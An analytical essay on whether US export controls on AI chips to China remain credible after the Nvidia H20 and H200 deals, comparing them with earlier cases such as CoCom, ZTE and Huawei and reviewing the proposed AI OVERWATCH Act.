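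These cards run the same Nvidia software as the H200. If most of them arrive, they will keep many Chinese developers on American technology without Washington having to license any H200s for that purpose. The orders also make it hard to accept the claim, in the headline of James' August article, that Chinese chips have "cornered" the home market.

Nvidia says in its August filing that being shut out of China's data centers has helped its competitors attract developers and customers. But it also attributes the lost H20 and H200 sales to the Chinese government, and warns that Beijing could keep it out even if Washington lifted the controls. Beijing could do so through efficiency standards that set how much computing a chip must deliver per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. If Beijing did block Nvidia's chips, Washington could not keep China dependent on them by allowing their export.

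### The Netherlands and Japan

Allied governments have less reason to restrict their own firms if they think Washington will let American firms back into the Chinese market. On that reasoning, one would expect the Netherlands and Japan to have loosened their controls on chipmaking tools after the H20 deal, or at least stopped adding to them.

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan dropped its tool controls in the months after the deal. The Netherlands kept the licensing requirements it had extended to more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. In October, Japan widened its "catch-all" rules, which let officials require a license for unlisted goods that might serve a foreign military. Japan had decided on that change in the spring, before the deal, so going ahead with it is evidence that the deal didn't deter Japan, but not that Japan was responding to the deal.

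The clearest case of an ally left exposed is the Netherlands, where the Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips. Wingtech was already on BIS's Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule of September 29, 2025, extended that list's restrictions to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of major decisions at the company. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and European carmakers warned of shortages.

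Within six weeks, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of its truce with Beijing. The Dutch suspended their order on November 19. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to be exempt from the restrictions. The Dutch minister responsible, Vincent Karremans, said he had acted because of poor management at the company, not American pressure.

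If Karremans is right, the timing was partly bad luck. Still, a European official deciding whether to act against another Chinese-owned company would remember that China retaliated against Europe's car industry and that the American rule was no longer in effect by mid-November.

Allied cooperation had visible limits well before the deals. The House Select Committee on China reported in October 2025 that Chinese customers had bought $38 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024 from the five largest toolmakers, which are American, Dutch and Japanese. That was 66% more than in 2022, when the main American controls began. China also accounted for about a third of the 2025 system sales of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Much of this trade was legal, and allied firms could still sell some tools that American firms couldn't.

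An ally that refuses to add controls may therefore be protecting these sales or avoiding Chinese retaliation, and would probably have refused before August 2025 too. Public statements don't help much in distinguishing these motives, because Tokyo, Seoul and the European Union were all negotiating over tariffs with Washington in 2025 and had good reason not to criticize the President's chip deals.

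### Samsung and SK Hynix

South Korea's main concern was its companies' factories in China. Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian. Since 2023 both companies had held standing permissions, known as validated end-user status, to bring in American chipmaking tools without applying for a license each time.

On August 29, 2025, less than three weeks after President Trump confirmed the H20 deal, BIS announced that it would withdraw these permissions at the end of the year. BIS said it would license the tools needed to keep the plants running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. It estimated that the change would add about 1,000 license applications a year. In the last days of December, the US government approved annual licenses that let both companies keep importing tools through 2026. TSMC received a similar license for its plant in Nanjing.

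BIS had a reasonable case on security grounds. Plants in China can train Chinese engineers and may be hard to protect from a Chinese government demand. BIS also pointed out that no American-owned chip plant there had the same privilege. An annual license also lets officials check that the tools are going where the companies promised.

The cost is that the companies can't count on the permission for as long as they need it. Suppose an improvement to a plant takes four years to pay for itself, and the chance of renewal is 90% each year. After the first year the company needs three renewals, and its chance of getting them all is

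0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

A project with a one-in-four chance of being stranded needs a much higher potential return. Washington may be content with that, since it doesn't want the plants to grow. But it can also ask for something else each year, and Korean officials saw from the H20 deal that licenses can come with a price.

In the same month that Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell Chinese companies a chip it had banned in April, it left factories owned by companies from an ally, South Korea, less secure. Seoul responded mostly by negotiating on the companies' behalf. That is consistent with a belief that American decisions are open to bargaining, but Seoul might have negotiated anyway because plants belonging to two of its largest companies were at stake.

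### Stockpiling and chip design

Chinese companies stockpiled H20s before the April 2025 ban. The Information reported that they had ordered at least $16 billion of the chips in the first three months of the year. Stockpiling is a sign that buyers believe the threat of a ban, but part of the rush came from firms that needed chips to run a very popular AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January.

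Nvidia used to respond to each new threshold by designing a chip just below it, and made the A800, H800 and H20 this way. In April 2025 Washington made this harder by requiring a license for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its speed of connection to other chips, or a combination of the two. Nvidia said in its August filing that a new product may face new controls by the time it is ready for market. The company also said it could no longer make a competitive data-center chip for wide sale in China that both governments would accept.

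Washington changed its licensing policy to fit two existing chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, after months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Neither company redesigned its chip for China. This is the strongest sign in the companies' behavior that the controls have lost credibility, because a company that expected the threshold to stay fixed would have its engineers design a chip to stay under it instead of sending its chief executive to lobby the President.

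Lobbying was common long before 2025, and a company with Nvidia's revenue would lobby heavily under any rules. But the result of lobbying changed, and other chip companies could see that too.

### Compliance

In the autumn of 2026 Nvidia began to restrict its customers. By November 7 it had reportedly told foreign cloud companies that they must earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The requirement came before Huang's resignation and BIS's remote-access rule, so neither can have prompted it, although Nvidia may have known that the rule was coming. Washington was already scrutinizing Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed.

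The requirement is loose enough that a cloud company with $1 billion in revenue could earn $490 million of it from Chinese customers. BIS's rule is based on computing power instead of revenue, so it covers large Chinese customers even when they are a small part of a provider's business.

On November 17, Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping H200-class products to China, but she gave no reason. Beijing's limits are the most obvious explanation, but the new American rule had appeared the day before, and Nvidia was trying to recover from the scandal around Huang. Harvey Jones, its new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace," according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

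Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and its compliance staff now report directly to it. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reports that Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, thought this might lead to "self-imposed restrictions" that would make the company lose its competitive edge. People who want the controls to work would welcome such restrictions.

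These steps suggest that companies still take the controls seriously. This is consistent with research on sanctions enforcement, in which large firms become careful when they see a serious risk of punishment. The pressure on Nvidia came largely from Congress and the press, so it may not last if they lose interest.

### What the companies tell investors

American companies have to describe serious risks in their securities filings, and investors can sue if the description is misleading. Lawyers therefore tend to list everything that could go wrong, and a company that dislikes a rule will use these disclosures to complain about it, so the accounting figures in the filings are more reliable than the warnings.

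AMD (2026) reported that the 2025 restriction on the MI308 cost it $800 million in the second quarter of that year. It reversed about $360 million of this, or 45%, in the fourth quarter after getting permission to sell, which left a net charge of about $440 million for the year. Nvidia did worse with the H20, taking a $4.5 billion charge and then selling very little in China.

In its filing, Nvidia treats export licenses as unreliable. It warns that they may be temporary and burdensome, and may include "financial or economic requirements" that the company or its customers can't or won't meet. It also warns that the government may change the rules "at any time," and that the company may lose the business before the licensing process ends.

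Nvidia disclosed that it hadn't been able to pass any of the 25% tariff on to Chinese customers and didn't expect to. The tariff therefore hasn't made the H200 more expensive for them, which could have pushed them toward Huawei.

The company has left Chinese data-center sales out of its forecasts even while holding licenses for hundreds of thousands of chips. By July 2026 it had committed $279 billion to suppliers for future production, so it is willing to plan years ahead for customers it trusts to buy, but not for Chinese customers while either government can stop the sale.

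## What happened when earlier export controls were loosened by exceptions and deals?

The chip deals are little more than a year old, too recent to show whether the controls will outlast them. American officials have granted exceptions to export controls since the early Cold War, and some of those controls lasted for decades while others collapsed within a few years. Five cases cover much of that range: the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, American satellites launched on Chinese rockets, encryption software, and the Chinese telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei.

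### CoCom and its exceptions

The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what not to sell to communist countries. CoCom began work in January 1950. It had no treaty and couldn't punish members, so the United States had to keep winning its allies' cooperation, as Mastanduno recounts in *Economic Containment*. US aid helped at first. In 1949, aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe.

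A firm that wanted to sell a listed item, such as a large computer, asked its own government for an exception. The government sent the request to the members' representatives, who met weekly in Paris. All of them had to approve it, and approval covered only that sale. They were supposed to decide within 18 days, plus extensions. The United States missed these deadlines more often than any other member, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

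From 1974 to 1977 the members considered about 5,300 requests. They approved 87% and rejected only 2%, with the rest withdrawn or pending. American firms made 42% of the requests, and the case counts list no rejections of American requests. In 1977 the members rejected 31 requests from other countries, and the United States objected to 30 of them.

The United States had a fairly innocent reason for requesting more exceptions than any other CoCom member. Computers made up 63% of the value of approved exceptions in 1977, and American firms led the world in computers. But the allies saw a government that lectured them about vigilance while requesting the most exceptions itself. One French official described CoCom as a place where countries blocked a rival's product until they could make it themselves.

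American reversals made this worse. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry Univac sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He changed his mind the following April, but a French firm got the contract. West German officials cited the episode with some bewilderment as an example of American unpredictability.

The allies stayed in CoCom despite all this. Members could declare a "national interest" exception and go ahead with a sale that the others opposed, but did so only about 12 times in CoCom's first 30 years. Exceptions may even have helped hold the group together. A US law of the early 1950s threatened to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, and approved exceptions gave presidents grounds for continuing the aid.

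The United States did less well when it bypassed CoCom's procedure. In 1962 it went through NATO to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline, because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West German companies had to cancel signed contracts, while Britain ignored the embargo. The pipeline opened about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe production.

CoCom also survived applying its embargo more loosely to China than to the Soviet Union. West German officials had warned in 1979 that CoCom might fall apart if China got better treatment. Washington stopped agreeing to exceptions for the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1985 the members agreed to handle exception requests for China faster, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls*, and CoCom lasted another nine years.

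The allies' suspicion of American motives lasted. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023) explains that by the 1980s they thought Washington was wording the control lists to catch European and Japanese products but not American ones. The allies had also become rich and had advanced manufacturers of their own, so they had more to lose and less reason to defer to Washington.

### The submarine propellers

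CoCom's best-known failure involved fraud rather than an exception. CoCom barred sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools that could cut along three or more axes at once. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four nine-axis machines for making ship propellers. The company told the Japanese trade ministry they were a simpler two-axis model for a civilian plant. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and gave its own government a similar story. Toshiba Machine sold four more machines in 1983. The eight machines cost about $28 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

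The story became public in 1987, and members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. A Japanese court later imposed a fine of $15,000, which Bown compares with Toshiba's $17 billion in annual revenue. The comparison is a little unfair, because the fine wasn't the main punishment and the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that the court convicted the subsidiary, Toshiba Machine. Japan also barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost an estimated $100 million or more in sales. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company.

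If Toshiba Machine earned about the same margin on all its exports, it stood to lose 100 for every 28 it gained. If it could keep its earnings either way, the deal became a bad bet once the chance of punishment passed

28 ÷ 100 = 28%

The real chance of detection was probably much lower. Nobody exposed the sales for six years, and investigators then learned that Kongsberg had been working with toolmakers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain on doubtful Soviet sales since the early 1970s. Poor detection was therefore a bigger weakness than the fine.

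The harm from the sale is hard to measure. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, and American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after it.

Congress authorized new penalties in 1988 for foreign companies that broke CoCom's rules. It also banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, but with exceptions, partly because the US military bought Kongsberg's missiles. Bown points out that harsher penalties could backfire, because an ally whose firms might face them has a reason to keep new products off CoCom's control list.

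The Berlin Wall fell a year later, so nobody learned how the penalties would have worked. In May 1990 President George H. W. Bush called for a "complete overhaul" of CoCom's control list (*Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Modifications of Export Controls*, 1990), and the members disbanded CoCom in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves each country to make its own licensing decisions.

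CoCom seems to have had some effect while it lasted. In 1978 a Pentagon official estimated that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of what CoCom implies for controls on China, cites this estimate but argues that the Soviet economy's inability to use foreign technology mattered more, and that China doesn't have this weakness.

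### Satellites on Chinese rockets

After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, Congress suspended exports of American satellites for launch in China. The President could waive the suspension by reporting that a sale was in the national interest. Presidents Bush and Clinton issued 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects between 1989 and 1998, according to *China*, a 2003 Congressional Research Service report on satellite exports. They occasionally refused, as in April 1991, when Bush allowed the export of Australian and Swedish satellites but not American parts for a Chinese one, citing missile proliferation. In 1992 he waived the suspension for that satellite too.

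The United States also used the launches to bargain over China's missile exports. It imposed sanctions in 1991 and 1993 because Chinese companies had sent missile technology to Pakistan, and lifted them in 1992 and 1994 after China promised to follow international limits. In November 2000 China made a further promise, and the United States agreed to resume processing satellite licenses. Ten months later the United States imposed sanctions on another Chinese company for supplying Pakistan.

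This should have been a good subject for a bargain, because the concession concerned a closely related danger. But the United States lifted sanctions in return for promises and could find out only afterwards whether China was keeping them. It did reimpose the sanctions, so China couldn't assume that one concession would settle the matter.

The waivers became a scandal because of two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket exploded while carrying a satellite built by Loral. Insurers wanted outsiders to check China's explanation, so a committee chaired by a Loral executive met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing. The committee gave its report to the Chinese before consulting the State Department's licensing officials. Space rockets and long-range missiles share much of their technology, so advice on finding faults in a rocket could also improve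 missiles. The House Select Committee later investigated and devoted a chapter of its report to the insurers.

In February 1998, while the Justice Department was investigating Loral, Clinton issued a waiver for another of its satellites. His national security adviser had warned him that Justice thought a waiver "could have a significant adverse impact on any prosecution." Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. The waiver already looked like a favor by the time Justice Department investigators reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced the decision.

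At least three classified studies reportedly found that the companies' help had harmed national security, but the commander of US forces in the Pacific said any transfers had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally."

Congress reacted strongly all the same. In June 1998 the House voted 409 to 10 to create the select committee, under the Republican Christopher Cox. Later that year, before the committee had finished, Congress moved satellite licensing from the Commerce Department back to the State Department, which had handled it until 1996. In December the committee's five Republicans and four Democrats agreed unanimously that China's acquisition of American technology had harmed national security. The companies later settled with the government without criminal charges:

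| Company | Year | Settlement, including required spending on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 2000 | $13 million |
| Loral | 2002 | $20 million |
| Hughes and Boeing | 2003 | $32 million |

Presidents had issued no further waivers by late 2003. When Congress loosened satellite controls again in its defense bill for 2013, it kept the ban on exports to China.

For nearly a decade, the waivers gave companies reason to see the ban as mostly a formality. The backlash produced a stricter control than the one presidents had been waiving. A chip company that relies on a president's permission today faces a similar risk, because Congress can take over a policy if it no longer trusts the executive branch to run it.

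### Encryption and the spare key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government generally refused to allow exports of products with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. In January 1997 a 40-bit key took 3.5 hours to break. At the same speed, a 56-bit key would have taken

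3.5 × 65,536 ≈ 229,000 hours

or about 26 years.

Permission to export 56-bit products was therefore valuable, and in October 1996 Vice President Gore offered it for two years to companies that submitted a plan to develop "key recovery," in which a third party holds a spare key that investigators can get with legal authority. The government would renew a company's permission every six months if the company was making progress. Companies could export products of any strength that already had key recovery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001).

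On paper, this was one of the better-designed export control bargains. It directly addressed the government's worry that criminals and foreign governments would use encryption officials couldn't read. The six-month renewals let officials end the arrangement with a company that didn't deliver. Within eight months, 37 companies had submitted plans, and the government had approved 32 and rejected none.

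The bargain still ended more than three months before its two years were up. In September 1998, Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products without any plan for key recovery, according to *Encryption*, from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS). In January 2000, the government dropped the key recovery requirement for most stronger products too. A company that had spent money on key recovery then had roughly the same export rights as one that had waited.

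Waiting had looked increasingly sensible. A 1997 survey found 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries. When one American company couldn't export its 128-bit program, it had a Swiss company rebuild the program from a printed book, because the book could be exported legally. The bureau replied that American products were better and still dominated the market. That was probably true, but buyers often chose on price and features.

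Domestic opposition mattered at least as much. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organizations formed a coalition against the controls. Some of them also belonged to an industry alliance for key recovery, preparing for either outcome. A bill to relax the controls later had 257 sponsors in the House, well over half its members. These events lowered the chance that the control would stay if companies refused to cooperate, which is p in the formula for when a target should concede.

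The administration's assurance that key recovery would remain voluntary inside the United States was also weak. In September 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told senators that he wanted manufacturers to be required to build it in. Vice President Gore said this was the FBI's view and not a change of policy, but a company could reasonably worry that developing the technology would make a mandate easier to impose.

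The permission then lost value because a privacy group showed in July 1998 that it could break a 56-bit key for less than $250,000, and companies wanted to sell something stronger. By that time the bureau was approving about 90% of applications for encryption licenses and had denied only 13 in a year. The 1996 offer probably delayed the end of the control by a couple of years. It is hard to blame the offer for failing to preserve the control, which had many other problems, including opposition from many American companies and foreign suppliers that could undercut it.

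### ZTE's 89 days

In 2017 the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE admitted 380 export violations, many involving shipments of American equipment to Iran. BIS fined it and suspended a ban on its buying American goods, on condition that it commit no further violations. A year later ZTE admitted that it had lied to BIS about disciplining 39 of the employees involved. BIS activated the ban on April 15, 2018.

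The export ban on ZTE covered even ordinary components and software, so the company couldn't keep its factories running. Fortune (2018) reported that ZTE suspended its main operations within four weeks.

President Trump tweeted that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business (*Tweets of May 13, 2018*). "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote, adding that he had instructed the Commerce Department to get it done. The tweet surprised many of his advisers and came without discussion among the agencies, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by WBUR (2018). American and Chinese officials were discussing ZTE alongside Chinese tariffs on farm goods.

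BIS reached a new settlement on June 8. ZTE had to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, which BIS could take if ZTE broke the terms. With the $361 million it had already paid, its total civil penalty came to $1.761 billion, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). The company also had to replace its whole management team and let compliance specialists work inside it for ten years, according to a law firm's note, *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). BIS lifted the ban on July 13, after 89 days.

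As with the H200, the President announced the outcome of the ZTE case and BIS wrote the conditions afterwards. But paying $1 billion and losing its management was a heavy punishment for lying about employee discipline, and the compliance team did reduce the risk of further violations. Other companies would have learned that breaking American rules is very expensive, but also that a foreign leader might persuade the President to overrule the officials enforcing them.

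ZTE survived. It replaced its board, resumed operations and reported a loss of about $1 billion for 2018. In 2022 an American judge found that it had violated its separate criminal probation but let the probation end without further punishment.

China's foreign ministry said the country appreciated the President's change of position on ZTE, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Foreign Ministry Applauds Trump's ZTE Tweet*. But the goodwill didn't last. The two countries imposed large tariffs on each other in July 2018, including Chinese tariffs on American soybeans. Later that month the American chipmaker Qualcomm gave up its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch company NXP because Chinese regulators hadn't approved it.

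Xi had called for faster work on "core technologies" within days of the ban, and his government kept pressing for it after the ban ended. The reprieve did little to reassure Chinese planners, who had just watched a large company stop work for lack of American parts and now knew that supply could change with politics in Washington.

In June 2018 the Senate voted to restore the ban on U.S. exports to ZTE as part of the annual defense bill. House and Senate negotiators removed that provision, and Congress instead barred federal agencies from buying ZTE and Huawei equipment. Lawmakers objected, but they didn't take control of the policy as they had in the satellite case.

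### Huawei's suppliers

BIS put Huawei, a much bigger target, on the Entity List in May 2019, which required American suppliers to get licenses to sell to it. A month later, after meeting Xi in Osaka, Trump said American companies could keep selling to Huawei, and BIS began issuing licenses that November.

Hardly anyone outside the government knew how many licenses BIS had approved for Huawei's suppliers until October 2021, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures covering about five months. From November 2020 to April 2021, BIS approved 113 licenses worth a total of about $61 billion.

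The $61 billion that BIS approved was a ceiling on sales, so it doesn't show that BIS had given up. It equaled nearly half of Huawei's 2020 revenue, and suppliers normally have several years to use a license. BIS also treated some goods more strictly than others. It let Qualcomm sell chips for older 4G phones to Huawei and let Intel sell it laptop processors, but generally refused to license chips for 5G equipment.

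While it was granting licenses, BIS was also tightening the most important part of the control. In 2020 it extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made with American tools or software, which cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The licenses were minor exceptions, and the control still did serious damage to Huawei, whose revenue fell by almost 30% in 2021.

In 2019 and 2020, the Commerce Department restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China while Trump's trade negotiator urged Beijing to buy more of both. Bown calls the result "a mess of policymaking." Chinese companies couldn't tell whether Washington wanted to cut them off or keep them as customers, and either way they had good reason to find other suppliers.

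American allies also complained that Washington was pressing them to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks while licensing American companies to sell to it. But the licenses influenced Britain less than the new, tighter American restrictions, which made Huawei's future supply of chips uncertain. Britain cited those restrictions in July 2020 when it decided to remove Huawei's equipment from its 5G network by 2027.

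Huawei recovered. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China by SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, and by 2024 its revenue was close to its 2020 peak. *Hard Then, Harder Now* says the company "roared back, arguably stronger," by developing its own technology, entering new businesses and writing its own operating system.

The licenses probably contributed less to this than the $61 billion suggests. They helped Huawei keep making money from laptops and older phones, but they didn't supply the advanced chips it most needed. For those it relied on stockpiles, on SMIC and, according to Moolenaar's letter to BIS, on TSMC wafers that Sophgo diverted. The ban also gave Huawei and SMIC a strong reason to work together. By the time BIS revoked Intel's and Qualcomm's licenses in May 2024, Huawei needed them much less.

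### How the cases compare

| Control | Who granted the exception | Was it public? | Did Washington consult allies? | Did the control survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom embargo | All member governments together | No | Yes, on every request | Yes, until after the Cold War |
| Satellite launches in China | The President | Yes, though license details weren't | No sign of it | Yes, and Congress made it stricter |
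| Encryption | The Commerce Department, under a presidential order | The terms were, but companies' plans weren't | Yes, though companies' plans were a domestic matter | No, mostly gone by 2000 |
| ZTE ban | The President, then BIS | Yes | No sign of it | No, BIS lifted it after 89 days |
| Huawei listing | BIS and other departments | No, until Congress released figures | No sign of it | Yes, and BIS made it stricter |

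The two controls with mostly secret exceptions, CoCom and the Huawei listing, both survived. One explanation is that people who don't hear about an exception don't learn that the rule is negotiable. But officials may also have found routine exceptions easier to keep quiet, and those threaten a control less even when they are public. Secrecy also kept the public from questioning the scale of the Huawei licenses until months after BIS had approved them.

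Whether Washington consulted allies doesn't predict which controls succeeded. A US envoy discussed encryption with other governments for years, but the control still collapsed. The satellite control became stricter even though Washington seems to have consulted nobody about the waivers. Consultation may still have made allies more willing to enforce CoCom's rules, an effect the table can't show.

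Presidents personally granted the exceptions in the satellite and ZTE cases, and Congress fought both. Congress had tolerated CoCom's exceptions much more readily, and officials handled those through a regular procedure. This is some reason to think that lawmakers object more to personal favors than to loose rules, and that a President who makes exceptions himself risks his authority.

The availability of other suppliers is at least as good an explanation for how long these controls lasted as anything in the table. Encryption had hundreds of foreign suppliers, and the control collapsed. CoCom became harder to manage as Europe and Japan caught up with American technology. If so, the controls on Nvidia's best chips should last for some time, whatever deals Washington makes over older ones, because few companies outside the United States can offer anything comparable, but they will weaken as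 Huawei improves.

These cases offer little evidence that exceptions alone destroy a control. Even the encryption bargain was an attempt to save a control that was already in trouble. The cases do suggest that exceptions affect how others interpret Washington's motives, as when allies suspected that commercial rivalry was behind CoCom's lists.

Five cases can't settle the question, though. The table compares four features, and even if each had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations, of which five cases could cover at most five. The cases also aren't independent. Huawei's managers had seen what happened to ZTE a year earlier, and the satellite scandal was still in the news when Congress debated encryption.

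These cases are also famous, and controls usually become famous when something goes wrong. Most of the 5,300 requests that CoCom considered from 1974 to 1977 never became well known. A fair test would compare controls with many exceptions to similar controls with few, but the licensing records it needs are mostly secret.

A control's survival is also an imperfect measure of its credibility. A control can stay in force for years after people have stopped expecting officials to apply it strictly, as the satellite ban did until 1998. Measuring credibility directly would require evidence of what Soviet planners or Huawei's managers expected at the time, but the record mostly covers their actions.

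None of the five cases gave the government a share of sales, so they don't show how a control holds up when the government earns money on every licensed sale. The closest precedent is ZTE's $1 billion payment, but that was a one-time BIS penalty for violations the company had admitted.

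## Would binding rules make chip controls more credible?

Congress took satellite licensing away from the Commerce Department in 1998 because it no longer trusted officials there to manage it. Congress is now considering laws that would limit officials' discretion over AI chip exports. Fixed rules are the standard remedy for a commitment problem, but they work only if they cover the decisions people distrust and someone applies them.

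### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 19, 2025, eleven days after President Trump announced the H200 decision. The bill would treat chip sales to China much like foreign arms sales. BIS would have to notify Congress before approving a license, and Congress would have 30 days to block it. The draft covered chips at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

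In June 2026 Mast offered a detailed version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) sorts data-center chips bound for China and other "countries of concern" into two tiers.

| Tier | Main thresholds | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | TPP of 4,800 or more, or memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more | H20, H200, MI325X | BIS may grant a license after notifying Congress |
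| Restricted | TPP of 21,000 or more, or 4,800 or more if first marketed after January 1, 2026 | B30A, B300 | BIS must refuse |

The bill fixes the method of calculating TPP as it stood on January 1, 2026. BIS therefore couldn't allow the B30A by rewriting the technical note that counts its 4-bit performance. The lower limit for new products would also stop Nvidia from designing a successor to the H200 for China. Oddly, this limit would make it illegal to sell a new chip with a TPP of 5,000, while the H200, about three times as powerful, could still get a license.

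Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt. The RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards that Chinese companies have ordered from Nvidia might qualify if BIS accepts that they are workstation products.

With each notice, BIS would send Congress the application, the proposed conditions and several certifications. One would be that the buyer has not supported, and will not support, China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities. That would be hard to certify for Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Another would be that the sale won't harm the American advantage in total installed computing power. Read literally, this condition would rule out every sale to China, because any chip installed there narrows the gap.

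Officials could read the certifications loosely, as BIS seems to have done with the conditions in its January 2026 rule. The bill makes this somewhat harder by requiring BIS to give Congress the analysis behind each certification.

The June text would also cancel every existing license for covered chips. BIS would have to refuse new applications until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the department could shorten the freeze by writing it quickly. In the strategy, the department would have to determine whether China would cut back its own chip production if it could buy American chips, which is the main factual dispute between supporters and opponents of the sales.

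### Where the bill stands

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version on April 30, 2026, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. By July, Senate negotiators planned to add it to the defense bill along with two related measures, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that a Chinese embassy spokesman warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

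On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and none of the three bills was law.

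The measures have a good chance of becoming law through the annual defense bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, and a President who dislikes one provision has to veto the whole bill. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

The version negotiators were discussing in December would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, so a ban that took effect at the end of 2026 could expire in mid-2028. Eighteen months is shorter than the two or three years an exporter needs to plan a product, and much shorter than the life of a Chinese chip factory. Such a ban would reassure people about the next few licensing decisions, but would do little to change their long-term forecasts unless they expected Congress to renew it.

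### What Congress has done about arms sales

Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the executive branch must notify Congress of large arms sales, usually 30 days in advance. Congress could originally block a sale by a vote of both houses, without the President's signature. The Supreme Court ended such legislative vetoes in 1983, so Congress now needs a joint resolution, which the President can veto. The AI OVERWATCH Act uses the same procedure.

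Congress has never blocked an arms sale with such a resolution. It has still changed several sales, as these cases show.

| Proposed sale | What Congress did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk air-defense missiles to Jordan, 1975 | Members objected | President Ford promised that Jordan would install them at fixed sites |
| Radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia, 1981 | The House voted against the sale, but the Senate fell short, 48 to 52 | President Reagan gave written assurances about their use, and the sale went ahead |
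| Missiles to Saudi Arabia, 1986 | Both houses voted to block the sale | Reagan vetoed the resolution, dropped the Stinger missiles from the sale, and survived an override by one vote |
| Weapons to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, 2019 | Both houses voted to block sales after the administration declared an emergency to skip the review | President Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the sales went ahead |
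| F-16 fighters to Turkey, 2024 | Senior members withheld their informal approval | The State Department notified the sale after Turkey accepted Sweden into NATO |

Congress has most of its influence over arms sales before the formal notice. By custom, the State Department first consults the leaders of the relevant committees and usually waits if one of them objects. Sales that the department drops at this stage are never counted as blocked, so the visible failures understate what the process achieves, as they do with sanctions threats, though nobody can say by how much.

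The Turkish case suggests that congressional review might not keep unrelated bargaining out of export controls and might instead add more people seeking concessions. Lawmakers used the fighter jet sale to obtain a concession on NATO membership.

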